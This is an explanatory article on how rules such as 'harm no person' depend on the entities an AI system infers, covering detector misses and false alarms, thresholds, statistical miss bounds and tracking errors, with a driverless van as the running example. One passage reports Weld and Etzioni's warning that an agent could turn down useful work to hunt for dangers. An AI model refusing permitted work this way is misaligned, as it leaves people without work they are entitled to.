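# Safety rules about people and other entities whose existence an AI system must infer

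## What a rule such as "harm no person" asks a machine to know

In the design of AI systems, a constraint is a rule that limits what a system may do, whatever its goal. The best-known example is "harm no person". It is the first of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his 1942 short story "Runaround", and it forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. Researchers have since written such rules for real machines. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, built part of Asimov's law into planning software. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents a way to generate written rules for robots automatically, in which AI models summarise undesirable situations into rules against them. It also introduces a set of safety tests named ASIMOV.

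Anyone who writes such a rule has to define harm, and Weld and Etzioni put that question first. But to follow the rule, a machine must also be able to tell who is there. It starts from camera pixels, laser returns or lines of text, none of which comes with a list of the people involved. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2015) writes in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, objects "seldom wear unique identifiers", so a system has to infer from raw data that they exist. The same goes for organisations, files and anything else that a constraint may protect, and the word "entity" covers them all.

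### The rule in logic

First-order logic, the standard formal language for objects and the relations between them, gives the rule a short form. Let *a* be an action the machine is considering:

∀x (Person(x) → ¬Harms(a, x))

The formula means that for every x, if x is a person, then action *a* does not harm x. Because the formula doesn't name anyone, it protects a stranger who walked in a minute ago as fully as the machine's owner, as a safety rule should.

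Whether an action *a* satisfies the rule "harm no person" depends on which entities exist. A possible world is one complete way things might be, including which entities exist and what is true of them. An action *a* satisfies the rule in a possible world if *a* harms no person in that world. The same action, such as reversing a vehicle, can therefore satisfy the rule in one possible world and break it in another where the only difference is that somebody is standing behind the vehicle.

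Weld and Etzioni's software shows how heavily a rule of this form depends on a complete inventory. Their agent plans a series of actions from a description of the starting state. The constraint *dont-disturb*(C) forbids any action that makes an instance of condition C false if it was true at the start. In their running example, the agent has to free some disk space, and C is "f has a copy on tape, or f is still a file", where f stands for every file. If a file has no backup, the planner must either archive it before deleting it or look for another way to free space.

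For this to work, Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has "complete and correct information" about the initial state. Without that information, the constraint protects only what the agent's description contains. If the agent archives every file in its description and then empties the directory, any file missing from the description is lost, even though the plan passed every test the planner ran. Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to weaken the assumption. They also warn that the other half of Asimov's law, the duty to prevent harm, causes more problems without complete information, since an agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

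### The entity list and the world

A system's entity list is the set of entities it currently represents as present, which may differ from the set actually present. A system that checks its constraint before acting can only check the entities on this list. It tests whether, for every x *on the list*, if x is a person, then action *a* does not harm x. The rule itself is not limited to the list, so an action that harms someone missing from it can pass the check and still break the rule.

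In the extreme case, the list is empty and every action passes, because a "for every" statement about nothing is automatically true (logicians call it vacuously true). If a van's camera fails and its software reports an empty yard, this check allows the van to reverse at any speed. A sensible engineer will add a separate rule about failed cameras, but "harm no person" does not contain one.

Formal rules for driving show where the list comes in. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving software, formalise nineteen rules, and the one at the head of their table is close to "harm no person":

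G (∀j ∈ V · p₀(t) ∩ pⱼ(t) = ∅)

G means "at every moment of the run". V is the set of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists; p₀ is the area the vehicle occupies and pⱼ the area that road user j occupies. The rule requires that p₀ and pⱼ never overlap for any j in V. When they do overlap, a score grades the violation by the kinetic energy that the vehicle loses and the person gains. The rule and the score can be this precise because the benchmark applies them to the results of a simulation. V is complete there because the program that generated the scene put every pedestrian into it, but on a real road nobody supplies V to the vehicle.

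The output of the car's perception software takes its place. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) develops a logic for stating what that output should look like. In this logic, "for all" ranges over the objects in a frame, meaning the entries the software has for one moment. One example frame holds three objects with the identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and object 2 is a cyclist with probability 0.57. A typical requirement is that each newly detected object gets a class within one second and keeps that class until the object disappears. Software can check this without any independent knowledge of the street, and the check catches real faults. In one short sequence of street images, for example, an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian in the third frame. But if a person has no entry in any frame,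 no requirement of this sort is violated. The reference labels in public driving data sets don't provide a perfect list either, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistencies when they ran their checks on them.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses s for the true scene and ŝ(x) for the scene that the sensing system reconstructs from raw data x. The part of the software that chooses actions receives ŝ(x), but whether anyone gets hurt depends on s. The two can differ because the system misses an object (a missed detection), reports a "ghost" object that isn't there (a false alarm), gets a position or speed wrong, or misreads what an object means, such as the colour of a traffic light.

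For ride comfort, the 2017 paper proposes a standard that accounts for the gap between the inferred scene ŝ(x) and the true scene s. An action chosen from ŝ(x) must score, in s, within a small margin of the best available action, except with some small probability. A constraint could be tested in the same way, with the machine using its list of what is in the scene to choose an action and the tester judging that action against what is actually there. The tester would need to know s, which developers can arrange for recorded drives, but a van in the middle of a manoeuvre has only its own reconstruction of the scene.

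The question also arises in runtime verification, where a monitor attached to a running system raises a signal when the system enters an unsafe state. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study monitors that receive reports over an unreliable channel, which may lose, repeat, corrupt or reorder them. They ask which properties can still be monitored reliably under these conditions. Their logic is so far propositional, meaning that it deals with whole statements and has no way to say "for every x". The problem is harder for "harm no person" because noise can change the set of people the rule ranges over as well as the reports about each of them.

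Asimov himself noticed the gap. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective points out that a robot can break the First Law unknowingly, for example by following an order to add something to a person's food without knowing it is poison. The detective rewords the law to forbid only what the robot knows will harm a person. A machine can check that version, but it does not protect people the machine does not know about.

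### Is someone there, is it the same one, is it a person?

Existence uncertainty means not knowing whether an entity exists, or how many there are. Observations of other things can give grounds for inferring that an entity exists, even when no one has observed it directly. Russell's example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from observations of Uranus.

Identity uncertainty means not knowing whether two observations or records concern the same entity. In 2002, CiteSeer, a search engine that builds its database from the reference lists of scientific papers, listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, because errors of spelling, punctuation and content in the citations made it count the same books repeatedly. A system can also make the opposite mistake and record two workers in matching orange vests, glimpsed a few seconds apart, as one person.

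A system may also fail to establish whether the thing it observes is a person. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not classify them consistently and so could not predict their path. This uncertainty is about perception and is separate from the moral question of which beings count as persons.

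Each doubt affects a different part of the formula. If the system misses a person, "for every x" doesn't cover them. If it merges two people into one entry, they share one x with one position, and the check clears the action only for that position. If it labels a person as something else, the entry is on the list but "if x is a person" comes out false, so the system never checks whether the action would harm them.

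### Closed and open universes

Russell names two assumptions that would remove the doubts about existence and identity. Under *unique names*, different names always refer to different objects. Under *domain closure*, the only objects are those that have names. Together they make a closed universe, in which every entity has exactly one name, given in advance. In an open universe neither assumption is made, so an entity may have no name or several.

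Suppose a system has on record that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. In a closed universe, Bill has exactly two children, but in an open universe he could have any number from one upwards. "William" and "Junior" may be two names for one boy, and Bill may have other children whom nobody has mentioned.

Even in a toy case, an open universe allows far more possible worlds than a closed one. Take two names, A and B, and one relation that may or may not hold from one thing to another. In a closed universe there are four ordered pairs (A with A, A with B, B with A, B with B), and the relation either holds or fails for each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. In an open universe there are infinitely many, because A and B may be the same thing and any number of other things may exist.

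Russell classes first-order logic as an open-universe language and database query languages as closed-universe. As a logical formula, "harm no person" is an open-universe statement that covers everyone who exists, whether or not they are on the machine's list of entities. But when the machine checks the rule against that list, it is in effect running a database query, which treats the list as the whole population and each entry as a separate individual. Doubt about whether something is a person is a different problem because it can also arise in a closed universe, where the object is on record and only one of its properties is in question.

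### A van in a loading yard

An invented example with round numbers makes it possible to follow these errors through. A driverless van reverses in a loading yard. On average two people are in the yard when it does so, and the detector finds each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The constraint is that the van must hit nobody. On average, then, 1.8 people get onto the entity list and 0.2 do not, which comes to one missed person for every five manoeuvres. (The average alone does not fix the chance that somebody is missing on a given occasion. That also depends on how the number of people varies from one delivery to the next.)

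If the list has one entry, a forklift driver by the gate who is well clear of the van's path, the check passes. In a closed universe, that is enough to satisfy the rule, because the driver is the only person there is. In an open universe, the check shows only that the van will not hit the driver, but the rule also covers any people missing from the list.

A report of nobody from the detector is still evidence, and probability theory gives a way to weigh it. Updating a probability on an observation means discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose a loader stands at a certain bay half the time, and the detector misses a person who is there 10% of the time but never reports a person who is not there. Before the detector reports, the probability that the loader is present but will be missed is 0.5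 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that the loader is absent is 0.5. If the detector then reports nobody, the probability that the loader is there falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

An open-universe probability model extends this reasoning to possible worlds that differ in which entities exist and which names refer to them. The loader is an easy case because it involves one known person who is either there or not, yet the probability that the loader is there is still 9 percent. "Harm no person" doesn't cover a 9 percent chance of a person. The question is which errors in the entity list lead to which violations, and whether designers can write the rule so that it still works despite those errors.

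## Missed, false and miscounted detections

The van in the loading yard gets its list of entities from a detector, which is software that turns a camera image or laser scan into entries such as "person, four metres behind". Missed detections and false alarms affect the "harm no person" check in opposite ways, and either can make a count of people wrong.

### From pixels to a list

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps that most current detectors follow. A neural network first proposes a large number of candidate objects. Each candidate has a box that marks its place in the image, a probability for each kind of object (person, bicycle, lorry) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network often proposes the same person several times with slightly shifted boxes, so the next step, non-maximum suppression, keeps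 the candidate with the highest score, deletes those whose boxes overlap it too much, and repeats this with the rest. The detector then discards every candidate whose score is below a threshold. The remaining candidates form the entity list for that frame.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran a popular detector, YOLOv8x, on 2,500 everyday photographs. On average, about 51 candidates per image remained after suppression with a score of at least 0.001. The score threshold determines how many of these reach the list of detections. The software's default is 0.25, but whoever deploys the detector can change it.

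The system can miss a person at any step. The network may propose no box for them, or give the box the wrong label or a score below the threshold. Suppression, which removes repeat boxes, can also delete a real person's box. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two loaders stand close together, and their boxes are level, equally tall and 60 pixels wide, with one 15 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 45 of the 75 pixels they span, so the overlap is 0.6. Taylor and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, so the software deletes one loader's box as a repeat of the other's.

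### Why a miss loosens the rule

The van's check has one condition for each person on the entity list. If list L contains everyone on list K and perhaps others, every action that passes the check with L also passes with K. A missed detection can therefore make the rule easier to satisfy but never harder, and the reverse holds for a false alarm.

If the detector misses a loader behind the van, the check allows the van to reverse. If it mistakes a stack of pallets for a loader, the van stops and the delivery is late. Staff will notice a van that keeps stopping for pallets, but a miss, as Taylor and colleagues put it, "leaves no trace at run time". Operators hear about false alarms every day and about misses mainly when somebody gets hurt, which gives them a reason to raise the detection threshold.

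False alarms can hurt people too. A car that brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian may be hit by the car behind. With enough phantoms on the list, every action may fail the check, and the planner then has to break the rule for somebody on the list without knowing who is real.

Common accuracy scores ignore the difference between the two errors. One standard score for detectors, MODA, is

1 − (misses + false alarms) / (real objects)

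If the test images contain 100 people, a detector scores 0.9 whether its only errors are ten misses or ten false alarms. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start from scores like this one and add a penalty for dangerous misses. Their method predicts where the vehicle and each real object will be during the time the vehicle needs to brake, plus a tenth. If a missed object comes closer than a safe distance, the method estimates the speed of impact and considers whether the object is a vulnerable road user or a vehicle with a crumple zone. It then applies a factor to the frame, from 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect down to 0 for one that would probably kill. The calculation needs the true position of everything in the scene, so it can be used only in tests.

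### From the list to the action

Two more pieces of software process the entity list before the vehicle acts on it. One predicts where each entry will be over the next few seconds, and the other plans a movement that avoids the predicted positions. The planner treats the ground a missed person is about to cross as free, because no path was predicted for them, and it avoids free ground along the predicted path of a phantom.

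Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often such errors end in a collision. In their simulator, a car has to cross a one-way street where five other cars have the right of way. Its controller picks a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach the middle of it. The researchers altered the information about the other cars on its way to the controller, and compared 9,661 runs of this kind with 8,695 ordinary ones. Deleting a real car multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.20, and adding a phantom car multiplied them by 2.23. (The odds are the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none, roughly 1 to 100 in the ordinary runs.)

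A phantom entry can only rule gaps out, but the controller then picks a different gap. Its position estimates are noisy in every run, so the new gap is presumably sometimes worse, which would explain the figure for phantoms. The effect also depended on which car the researchers chose. Errors about the first or second car raised the odds of a collision five- or sixfold, while errors about the third cut them to a quarter.

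The collision odds rose with the probability of an error, reaching 8.53 times the baseline when that probability was 50%. The smallest distance between the cars shrank by about 1.6 metres on average, but it shrank almost as much when the error had a 1% chance as when it had a 50% chance. Something other than the injected errors may therefore have differed between the two batches of runs.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk over thousands of hours of driving, using a model in which a car moves at random between eight states. The states differ in whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is fast or slow, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human drivers. If the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the modeled chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours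 of driving is about 0.1%. If it overlooks one in 10,000, the chance is about ten times smaller. Wrong responses to hazards the car *had* detected lead to a higher chance, 1.2% at the higher of the two failure rates tested.

That comparison assumes that the car in these perception runs always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay (the model's averages range from about one to three seconds) and that no accident happens in the meantime. The 0.1% therefore excludes hazards that the detector never picks up. Popov and colleagues also call their two miss rates "likely very optimistic". The model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so it gives no figure for pedestrians.

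Driverless cars on real roads combine several sensors over many frames, and their safety record is good. Waymo calculates that its robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Fortune, which reported the 82% in November 2026, put the distance at more than 270 million driverless miles through June. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These figures cover crashes from every cause, so they do not measure how often the cars fail to detect somebody.

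### Ten looks at the same person

A moving vehicle gets many chances to detect the same person. If the detector misses a person in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing them in ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose the detector misses the same 1% of people in every frame, perhaps because they are crouching or their clothes match the wall behind them. It misses everyone else in about 9.1% of frames, so the overall miss rate is still 10%. After ten frames it has almost certainly found all the others but none of the 1%, so the risk of missing a person stays at about 1%, a hundred million times the first figure. A test on single frames could not distinguish these two detectors, because both miss 10% of people.

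The length of each miss matters as well as the miss rate. A detector with a 10% miss rate may lose a person for a tenth of a second about once a second, or for five seconds about once every 50 seconds. A van reversing at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during the short miss and 7.5 metres during the long one.

A perception error model lets engineers include such patterns when they design a vehicle's controller. It describes only the errors of cameras and neural networks, without simulating the systems themselves, and treats the perceived world as the actual world plus an error. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent misses as a Markov chain, a process that switches at random between modes such as "detected" and "missed" at fixed average rates. They also add random noise to the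 measurements. They prove a condition under which the vehicle's average squared deviation from its target, such as the right distance to the car ahead, stays within a bound.

The general condition uses matrices, but a case with one dimension and two modes shows what it requires. Suppose that the deviation shrinks at rate *s* while the vehicle detects the object and grows at rate *g* while it does not. Misses begin at rate *a* and end at rate *b*. The condition then becomes

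b > 2g + ga/s

Misses must end quickly enough to offset how much the deviation grows during them. If *g* is 0.5 per second, *b* must be more than 1 per second, so the average miss must last less than a second. If the detector misses someone in every frame, *b* is zero, and the condition fails however good the controller is.

Even when the condition holds, it limits only an average, so a single large deviation is still possible. The controller in the proof may also respond differently in each mode. That works for a car that has just disappeared from view, because the vehicle can detect the loss. But with a person who was never detected, the vehicle has no sign that it is in the "missed" mode.

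The fault-injection experiment also suggests that persistent errors are more dangerous than intermittent ones. Errors that lasted the whole run multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86, compared with 2.34 for errors that could come and go within a run. The 3.86 probably understates the effect, because Nascimento and colleagues decided at random at the start of each such run whether the error would occur at all, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Under that design, fewer than one in five of those runs contained any error.

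Detectors tend to keep missing a person when the cause is something about the person or scene that does not change between frames. A pedestrian may change pose within a second, but a child stays small and night lasts for hours, so more frames may not help. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than others. The study itself compares how eight detectors' miss rates vary with a pedestrian's pose, including the position of the legs and elbows and the direction the body faces. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier studies of face detection disagree about whether detectors perform better on men or women, but consistently find that they perform worse on dark-skinned people.

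### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold puts more of the people present on the list, along with more things that are not people. Taylor and colleagues express the choice as a single number, λ (lambda), which is how many false alarms the operator would accept to avoid one miss. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is real. Keeping the candidate costs 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it costs p misses on average, each as bad as λ false alarms. Keeping it is at least as good when

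1 − p ≤ λp, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the detector should keep candidates that are at least 50% likely to be real. With λ = 10, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%, which is also the probability that the loader was at the bay given that the detector had reported nobody. An operator who would accept ten or more needless stops to avoid missing one person should have the van treat the loader as present. Under an absolute reading of "harm no person", no number of false alarms would outweigh a miss. The limit would fall to zero, so the detector would keep every candidate and the van would hardly ever move.

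The formula needs accurate probabilities. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate *p* from the detector's output, using 21,831 labelled road images. When they tried it on photographs of traffic in fog, 17% of the candidates with estimates near the 9.1% limit were real, so those estimates were too low by almost half.

A threshold that works by day may also fail at night. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days that missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, counting both vehicles and people. Lower thresholds could reduce the misses to 20%, but they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No practical threshold would have detected 11 to 18% of the objects, because they had no matching candidate even at a score of 0.001. These results are for a single camera and a detector without special training for bad weather. A vehicle with laser sensors and radar has other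 ways to find the same objects.

### What a statistical bound covers

The 20% was a limit that Taylor and colleagues had chosen in advance, and they kept to it with conformal risk control. This method sets a detector's threshold so that a statistical guarantee holds, whatever is going on inside the detector. It starts with *n* labelled images that played no part in the detector's training. For each possible threshold τ, one works out what fraction of the objects in each image the detector misses, and averages these fractions to get R(τ). One then picks the highest threshold for which

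n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on misses. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, for example, the average fraction missed in those images may be at most 19.2%. The expected fraction missed in a new image is then no more than α.

The guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses the method to limit the miss rate of a fire alarm, and the same requirement applies there. Weather breaks this requirement, because a van in fog gets one foggy image after another. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, with a single threshold for all weathers, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, well over the limit. With separate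 thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed between 18.8 and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But separate thresholds require the vehicle to identify the weather, and the camera-based estimators that the researchers tried could not reliably identify fog.

Even when the images are exchangeable, the guarantee applies only to an average. Andéol and colleagues stress that it does not hold for every image, and that no method could guarantee this without further assumptions. An average can also hide a high miss rate in one group. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child, and the detector misses 11% of children and 1% of adults. The overall miss rate is 2%, which meets a limit of 2% even though a child is eleven times as likely as an adult to be missed. Calibrating separately for children would reveal the gap, provided the labelled images record which pedestrians are children.

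The guarantee also concerns the *fraction* of people missed, while "harm no person" forbids the van from harming anyone at all. A detector that misses 2% of people will miss an average of one person in a scene with 50 in view.

Some conformal guarantees do not cover missed people. They ensure that a box encloses its object, or that a set of possible labels includes the right one, but only for objects the detector has found. In their survey of the field, Taylor and colleagues conclude that a guarantee covers missed objects only if the method calibrates the confidence threshold itself, as conformal risk control does here, or enlarges the boxes until they take in the missed objects. Enlarging cannot work when the detector has drawn no boxes in an image.

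### Counting people

Some safety rules contain a number, such as the most people a room may hold. Suppose the limit is 20 and 21 people are in the room. A detector that finds each person with probability 0.9, independently of the others, will count all 21 only 11% of the time (0.9²¹). In the other 89% of cases, the breach goes unnoticed unless false alarms bring the count above 20.

If the detector is known to miss 10% of people, dividing its count by 0.9 gives the right number on average. That helps with a limit on the number of people, but it doesn't help the van avoid hitting those the detector missed, because the corrected count doesn't give their positions. The correction is also less reliable in a crowd. People block one another from view and suppression deletes overlapping boxes, so the miss rate rises with the number of people, which is the number being estimated.

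Andéol and colleagues show how to calibrate a threshold for counting. One of their measures records an error whenever the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects. Surplus boxes don't count as errors, because conformal risk control requires a measure of error that never gets worse as the threshold falls. The measure also doesn't depend on where the boxes are, so if the detector misses a loader and mistakes a lamp post for a person, the count is still correct. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can raise the same problem if it replies with only a number, because nobody can match that number to individual people.

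Rules that require a minimum number of people can also reverse the asymmetry between misses and false alarms, making false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a crane may lift a load only while at least two spotters are watching. If the detector misses a spotter, the lift is merely delayed, but if it mistakes a coat on a hook for a second spotter, the lift can go ahead with only one person watching.

| Rule | Errors that can let a violation pass |
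|---|---|
| Harm no person | A missed person |
| At most 20 people in the room | A count that is too low |
| Lift only with at least two spotters | A count that is too high |
| Lock the building once as many people have left as came in | A person missed on the way in, or counted twice on the way out |

A low threshold is therefore cautious for "harm no person" and the limit on the room, but it makes the crane rule less safe. A site that uses both kinds of rule may need two entity lists from the same camera, with a low threshold for people the system must avoid and a high one for people it relies on.

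### Acting on a doubtful reading

A system can also allow for errors after the detector has produced its list. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. The method trains a model on past data to estimate which true situations could have produced a given reading. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these. For example, if the reading gives the distance to the car ahead as 20 metres, and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23, the controller acts as if it were 14.

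Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With the true positions as input, the car finished safely in all of them. With the detector's output, the car hit the one ahead or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and in these runs the car took only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the model's range of possible situations did not always include the true one.

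In that experiment, a situation consists of the car itself, the lane and one car ahead. The correction can move that car closer but cannot add a second car or a pedestrian. Protecting people the detector has missed would require the range to include situations with more people than the entity list contains, which means giving up the closed universe.

When the system is unsure what an object is, a simpler safeguard is to treat it as a person unless there are good grounds to rule that out. With this safeguard, the safety rule would still have covered the pedestrian in the Tempe crash, despite the inconsistent classification. The system also has to predict the object's movement as if it were a person. Unlike a pallet, a person may step in any direction, so the van has to leave more room around anything that might be a person.

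Conformal methods offer a way to decide what counts as good grounds. They can give each detected object a set of labels that contains the right one with high probability, and the van can treat the object as a person whenever "person" is in the set. How useful this is depends on the size of the sets. When Taylor and colleagues reran four versions of the method by Andéol and colleagues, the average set size ranged from 0.75 to 67 labels. Sets averaging 67 labels will often include "person", so the van will stop for most things in the yard.

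The safeguard makes the van more cautious under "harm no person" but less cautious under the crane rule, because an unidentified object would count as a spotter. It also works only on obstacles that have been detected. If the camera and laser data have produced no entry, the van has no object to treat as a person.

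## Keeping track of who is who over time

A detector produces a new list of entities for every frame. The list doesn't show that the "person, four metres behind" is the loader who was five metres behind a moment ago, yet many rules depend on that link. The van needs it to work out the loader's walking speed and direction. A rule such as "phone nobody more than seven times a week" needs links that hold for a whole week.

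Data association is the step of deciding which observations concern the same entity. A track is the record that links successive observations to one supposed entity, and a tracker is the software that maintains these records.

### How a tracker works

Most current trackers run a detector on each frame and then link the detections across frames. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes this basic procedure and tests its parts one by one.

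For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every tracked person should be, usually by assuming that they keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. If a loader was 10 metres along the yard and walking at 1.5 metres per second, the predicted position a tenth of a second later is 10.15 metres.

The tracker then matches its predictions to the new detections. The basic measure is how much the predicted box overlaps the detected one, and the tracker rules out pairs that overlap too little. It has to consider all the pairs together because each detection can go to only one track. Ten tracks and ten detections allow more than 3.6 million complete pairings, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

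Next, the tracker updates each matched track with a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the prediction and the detection. If the loader's predicted position is 10.15 metres, the detected position is 10.25 metres, and both get equal weight, the new estimate is 10.20 metres.

A detection that matches no track may be a newcomer or a false alarm. The tracker starts a provisional track for it and confirms the track once it has lasted a minimum number of frames. Yang and colleagues got slightly better results with a minimum of two frames than with three. Their final tracker also does not start a track if the new box overlaps an existing track too much. This prevents duplicates, but it can leave a real person without a track if they are close to someone else.

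When a track matches no detection, the tracker keeps predicting the person's position for a while in case they reappear, then drops the track. In Yang and colleagues' final version, the wait is about one second, so a loader who crouches behind a pallet for two seconds is treated as a new person when they reappear. Doubling the wait made almost no difference to the scores on their test videos.

### Splits, merges and swaps

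One person may have two tracks (a split), two people may share one track (a merge), or two people may exchange tracks (a swap). These errors can happen even when the detector has found everyone.

If a system splits one person into several records, it can exceed a limit that applies per person. Suppose a company's software is allowed to phone each customer at most seven times a week, and one customer has two records, "Katherine Jones" with a mobile number and "Kate Jones" with a landline. The software counts calls separately for each record, so it can phone her fourteen times a week without either count going above seven. In general, a limit of *n* per person becomes *kn* for someone with *k* records.

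The same happens with cameras. If a worker may spend at most 30 minutes at a time in a cold store, and the tracker starts a new track for them every 20 minutes, the recorded time never reaches 30 minutes. The longer the period a rule covers, the more likely a track is to break during it. If a track has a 1% chance of breaking in any minute, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 minutes, but less than a 1% chance of lasting an eight-hour shift.

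Splitting one loader into two tracks weakens the rule "harm no person" less, because the rule still covers that loader. But the new track starts without a history, so at first the van has no estimate of the loader's speed or direction.

Merging two people's records breaks rules that require an action for each person. Suppose a quarry may start blasting only after its software has warned every worker in the area. If two workers named J. Silva share one record, the software marks that record as warned after messaging one of them, and the other hears nothing. The same merge would be harmless under the limit on phone calls, because the two Silvas would get at most seven calls between them.

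Rules that treat people differently fail when a tracker swaps those people's identities. Suppose a hospital robot may film only patients who have consented, and Ana has consented but Ben has refused. They walk towards each other along a corridor, stop to talk, and then each turns back. The tracker assumes that they will keep walking, so it predicts Ana half a metre to the right of the meeting point and Ben half a metre to the left. Each is actually where it predicted the other would be. The tracker exchanges their tracks because that makes both predictions exactly right, whereas keeping them would leave both a metre out. Ana's consent is now attached to Ben, so the robot films him. A test of the detector would not reveal the error, because the number of people and their positions are all correct.

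A stricter limit on matching reduces merges and swaps but produces more splits, so no single setting is cautious for every rule. A designer can instead handle doubtful links differently for each kind of rule. If two records might belong to one person, the software can count them as one person for a limit on calls and as two people for a duty to warn. Consent can lapse whenever two tracks have come close enough to be confused, so the robot has to ask again. Alternatively, the software can assign a probability to each possible link instead of committing to one.

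### How tracking scores count identity errors

Developers compare trackers by their scores on test videos. The oldest of the three common scores is MOTA. As *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) defines it, MOTA adds identity switches to the errors that MODA counts:

1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / (real objects)

Each term is a total over all frames. A switch normally counts once, when a real person's track number changes, no matter how long the wrong number lasts.

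The second score, IDF1, pairs each real person with at most one track for the whole video and counts only observations within those pairs as correct. *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (2026) describes it as particularly sensitive to broken tracks and identity switches.

The third, HOTA, is the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy, as *GTATrack* (2026) explains. To calculate association accuracy, one takes each correct detection and looks at the person and the track involved. According to the formula in *PMMA* (2026), the detection scores

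shared / (shared + person only + track only)

"Shared" is the number of frames in which this person has this track. "Person only" counts the person's other frames, and "track only" counts the track's other frames. Association accuracy is the average over all correct detections.

The same error can produce very different scores. Suppose a video has 1,000 frames, the detector makes no mistakes, and one identity error happens halfway through. If two people swap tracks, there are two switches among 2,000 real objects (two people in each of 1,000 frames), so MOTA is 1 − 2/2,000 = 0.999. Each person has the right track for only half the video, so IDF1 is 0.5. Association accuracy is 500/(500 + 500 + 500), or one third, which makes HOTA 0.58. The other rows are calculated the same way.

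| Error halfway through the video | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people swap tracks | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One person's track splits in two | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One person leaves, and a newcomer gets their track | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The merge in the last row gets a perfect MOTA because neither person's track number ever changes, yet it could lead a system to apply one person's consent to another. IDF1 is the same in all three cases, although the errors break different kinds of rule. To choose a tracker for a call limit or a consent rule, a developer would need separate counts of splits, merges and swaps.

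Recent results show the same gap between detection and identity. *VLA-ReID* (2026), a paper on objects that look very similar, notes that detection errors often dominate MOTA. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers who look alike, the final tracker by Yang and colleagues reached a MOTA of 92.7 out of 100, but an IDF1 of only 66.1 and an association accuracy of 49.7. Their improvements to the basic tracker raised association accuracy by 14 points but MOTA by less than 2.

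On MOT17, where people mostly walk in straight lines and look different from one another, the same tracker had a lower MOTA (81.0) but a much higher association accuracy (72.5). Judged by MOTA alone, it would seem to have done better on the dancers. Comparing appearances helped little with the dancers. Matching by appearance alone gave a HOTA of 31.6, compared with 60.2 for position alone and 62.9 for a weighted mix of the two. Workers in identical orange vests could pose a similar problem.

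None of the three scores directly measures how long each identity error lasts. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) measured this on MOT17 videos, which run at up to 30 frames per second. With ByteTrack, an earlier tracker, a person kept the wrong identity for 33 frames on average, or at least 1.1 seconds. The median was 11 frames, so a minority of long errors pulled up the average.

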